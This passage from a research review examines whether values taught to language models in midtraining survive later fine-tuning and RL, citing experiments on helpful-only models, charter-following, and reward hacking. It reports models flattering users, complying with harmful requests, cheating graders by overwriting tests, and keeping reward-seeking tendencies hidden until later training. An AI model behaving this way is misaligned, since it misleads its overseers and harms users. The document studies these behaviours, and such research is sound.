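The regret might partly reflect a habit of agreeing with users, since a question about a harmful answer can sound like a complaint. This sycophancy was common in these models, but it can't easily explain all of the regret, because one kind of training reduced the regret and left much of the sycophancy in place.

That training added conversations about a constitution written for a helpful-only model, and in some versions documents about it too. Models also trained on the documents very rarely expressed regret and learned to comply without citing their rules. Haiku trained only on the conversations often wrote that it should be helpful under its constitution, while the version also trained on the documents almost never mentioned the constitution and just did the task.

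The models could comply with most harmful requests while still speaking in favour of refusal, and training on text about their character changed what they said. This suggests that the content of training matters more than its length, although the models trained on this text also had more data in total. The change was still incomplete, as the Haiku model trained on the text often said it was trained to be harmless when asked about its training.

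Some of this persistence may come from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of general text. The researchers taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths examples, and some of those models still often refused harmful requests. A developer who trains a model to comply may therefore have to overcome the effects of pretraining as well as those of the safety training that came just before.

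### Values taught before later training

Researchers often use midtraining to control when a model learns a value. Midtraining means training on documents after pretraining and before the usual fine-tuning. Researchers can vary the number of documents and the training that follows.

Taught values survive best when later training agrees with them. Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining a model's rules, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of behaviour that followed those rules. At every number of examples, models trained on both misbehaved less as agents than models trained on the examples alone.

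The results are weaker when the later training is about something else. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes two models, each about the size of o4-mini, trained on roughly 340 million tokens of stories about AIs. One model's stories showed AIs behaving well, and the other's showed them behaving badly. OpenAI then trained both models on maths, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. The models still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions resembling the stories. They mostly scored alike in ordinary chats, and neither differed significantly from a model trained without the stories when results were averaged over the agent tasks.

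The reasoning training may not have erased anything, since the stories' influence may never have extended far beyond situations like those in the stories. The final scores would be the same in either case, but the difference in the agent tasks would shrink as training continued only if the training was erasing that influence.

A few later training examples that oppose the taught value can be enough to reverse the model's choices. In the study by Baines and colleagues, clerks learned a charter for assigning crews to voyages. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with assignments that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's. The table shows how often the model chose the charter's crew in new cases where the charter and cost conflicted. About half of the midtraining text described the charter, and the rest was ordinary text.

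| Model | Midtraining tokens | Charter choices, no opposing examples | Charter choices, 164 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 39% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

More midtraining made Gemma follow the charter much more closely when no other training opposed it, but barely reduced the effect of the 164 examples. Increasing GLM's midtraining more than fivefold raised its rate of charter choices after those examples by only four points.

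The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished them favoured price. This makes the result less surprising than it looks from the small number of distinguishing examples alone.

After 190 million tokens of midtraining, GLM still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as a copy trained without the 164 examples. Baines and colleagues held these conversations separately from the assignments, so the answers don't show how the model would have explained picking the cheaper crew.

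In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 4 on the charter documents, then used RL on assignments where both motives earned the same reward. When the model reasoned about cases where the motives conflicted, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheaper one. It may have ignored the charter's later rules, which would contradict its reasoning, or it may have forgotten them and used price to choose between the remaining crews. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell which.

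Values last longer when most of the later examples support them. Baines and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues on model spec midtraining, replacing some of about 10,000 examples of good behaviour with bad ones. With no bad examples, the midtrained Qwen2.5 32B misbehaved in 6% of agent tests. This rose to 31% with 2% bad examples and 67% with 20%, the same rate as the ordinary model without this training. With the same method and kind of data, Qwen3 32B reached its ordinary rate of 51% only when 80% of the examples were bad.

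Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported a gentler decline for Qwen2.5. But their curve started at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad examples, although they reported 5% elsewhere in the same paper. Baines and colleagues tested the released model and measured about 3%. The original curve started near its ceiling and had little room to rise, which probably made midtraining look more resistant than it was.

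### Older associations and hidden ones

Jose and Stastny's experiment is hard to classify as either agreement or opposition. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterward, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it. Jose and Stastny then ran 24 steps of RL that rewarded cheating, which was consistent with the documents.

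Learning to cheat made the model behave badly elsewhere, which shouldn't have happened if it had fully accepted the documents. On a scale where higher scores mean more misalignment, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Using a prompt during RL that called the cheating acceptable prevented the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny think that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that the documents changed the model's opinions without breaking this link.

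The same method also worked when the model had no earlier association to undo. The model was first trained on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences. After RL taught it to cheat, it appealed to consequences more often when giving reasons. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone. The RL didn't mention ethics, but it brought out reasons that the documents had taught.

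Unlike the gambler, Jose and Stastny's model adopted new words while an older association still affected its behaviour. Their documents increased misbehaviour on one test even before RL, which complicates the comparison, but the scores after RL were still higher when the researchers left that test out.

Later training can also hide a taught tendency without removing it. Hu and colleagues trained a Claude Haiku base model on documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, and its rate of cheating rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic training in helpfulness and harmlessness then removed most of the serious effects, including nearly all attempts to overwrite the tests that graded its code, but small increases in subtler cheating often remained.

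In a further experiment, models were trained only to be helpful, after which they very rarely reasoned about reward, whether or not they had read the documents. All of the models were then rewarded for cheating, and those that had read the documents wrote about seeking reward substantially more often than the others. Someone who tested the models between the two stages would have concluded that the documents no longer influenced them.

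Misaligned models can also recover quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored good behaviour in a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred benign examples. This suggests that the harmful training had not destroyed what the model had learned about behaving well.

The kind of later training matters as well as its amount. Hu and colleagues also wrote documents in which Claude never cheats. The documents' effect was still visible after RL for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised training replaces more of what the model had learned because its examples come from outside the model, whereas RL trains on answers the model already tends to write.

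### Is there a general threshold?

These results don't establish a general threshold of training beyond which old values disappear. In one experiment, training on 164 examples reversed a model's choices. In another, training on 4,500 harmful answers barely changed a model's choices when it reasoned first. The experiments differ in the model, the task and how strongly the remaining examples supported the old behaviour, so averaging their thresholds would be meaningless.

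Most of these thresholds also apply to models' choices rather than their words. Baines and colleagues compared what their models said only with and without the 164 examples. The model might have stopped endorsing the charter after 1,640 opposing examples, or it might have kept reciting it however many were used. The helpful-only models show that old values can remain in a model's words after its behaviour has been extensively retrained, but they don't show how much more of the same training would remove them.

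To find a threshold at which the gambler stops citing its old cautious reasons, a researcher could train separate copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different gambles, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate, and measure the retained-reason rate for each. The researcher could train other copies on the 1,000 gambles for more passes or at a higher learning rate, then train all the copies on unrelated tasks and test them again, with reasoning on and off. If caution had vanished from a model's explanations, the researcher could train it on a few cautious examples and check whether caution returned faster than it developed in a model that had never been cautious.
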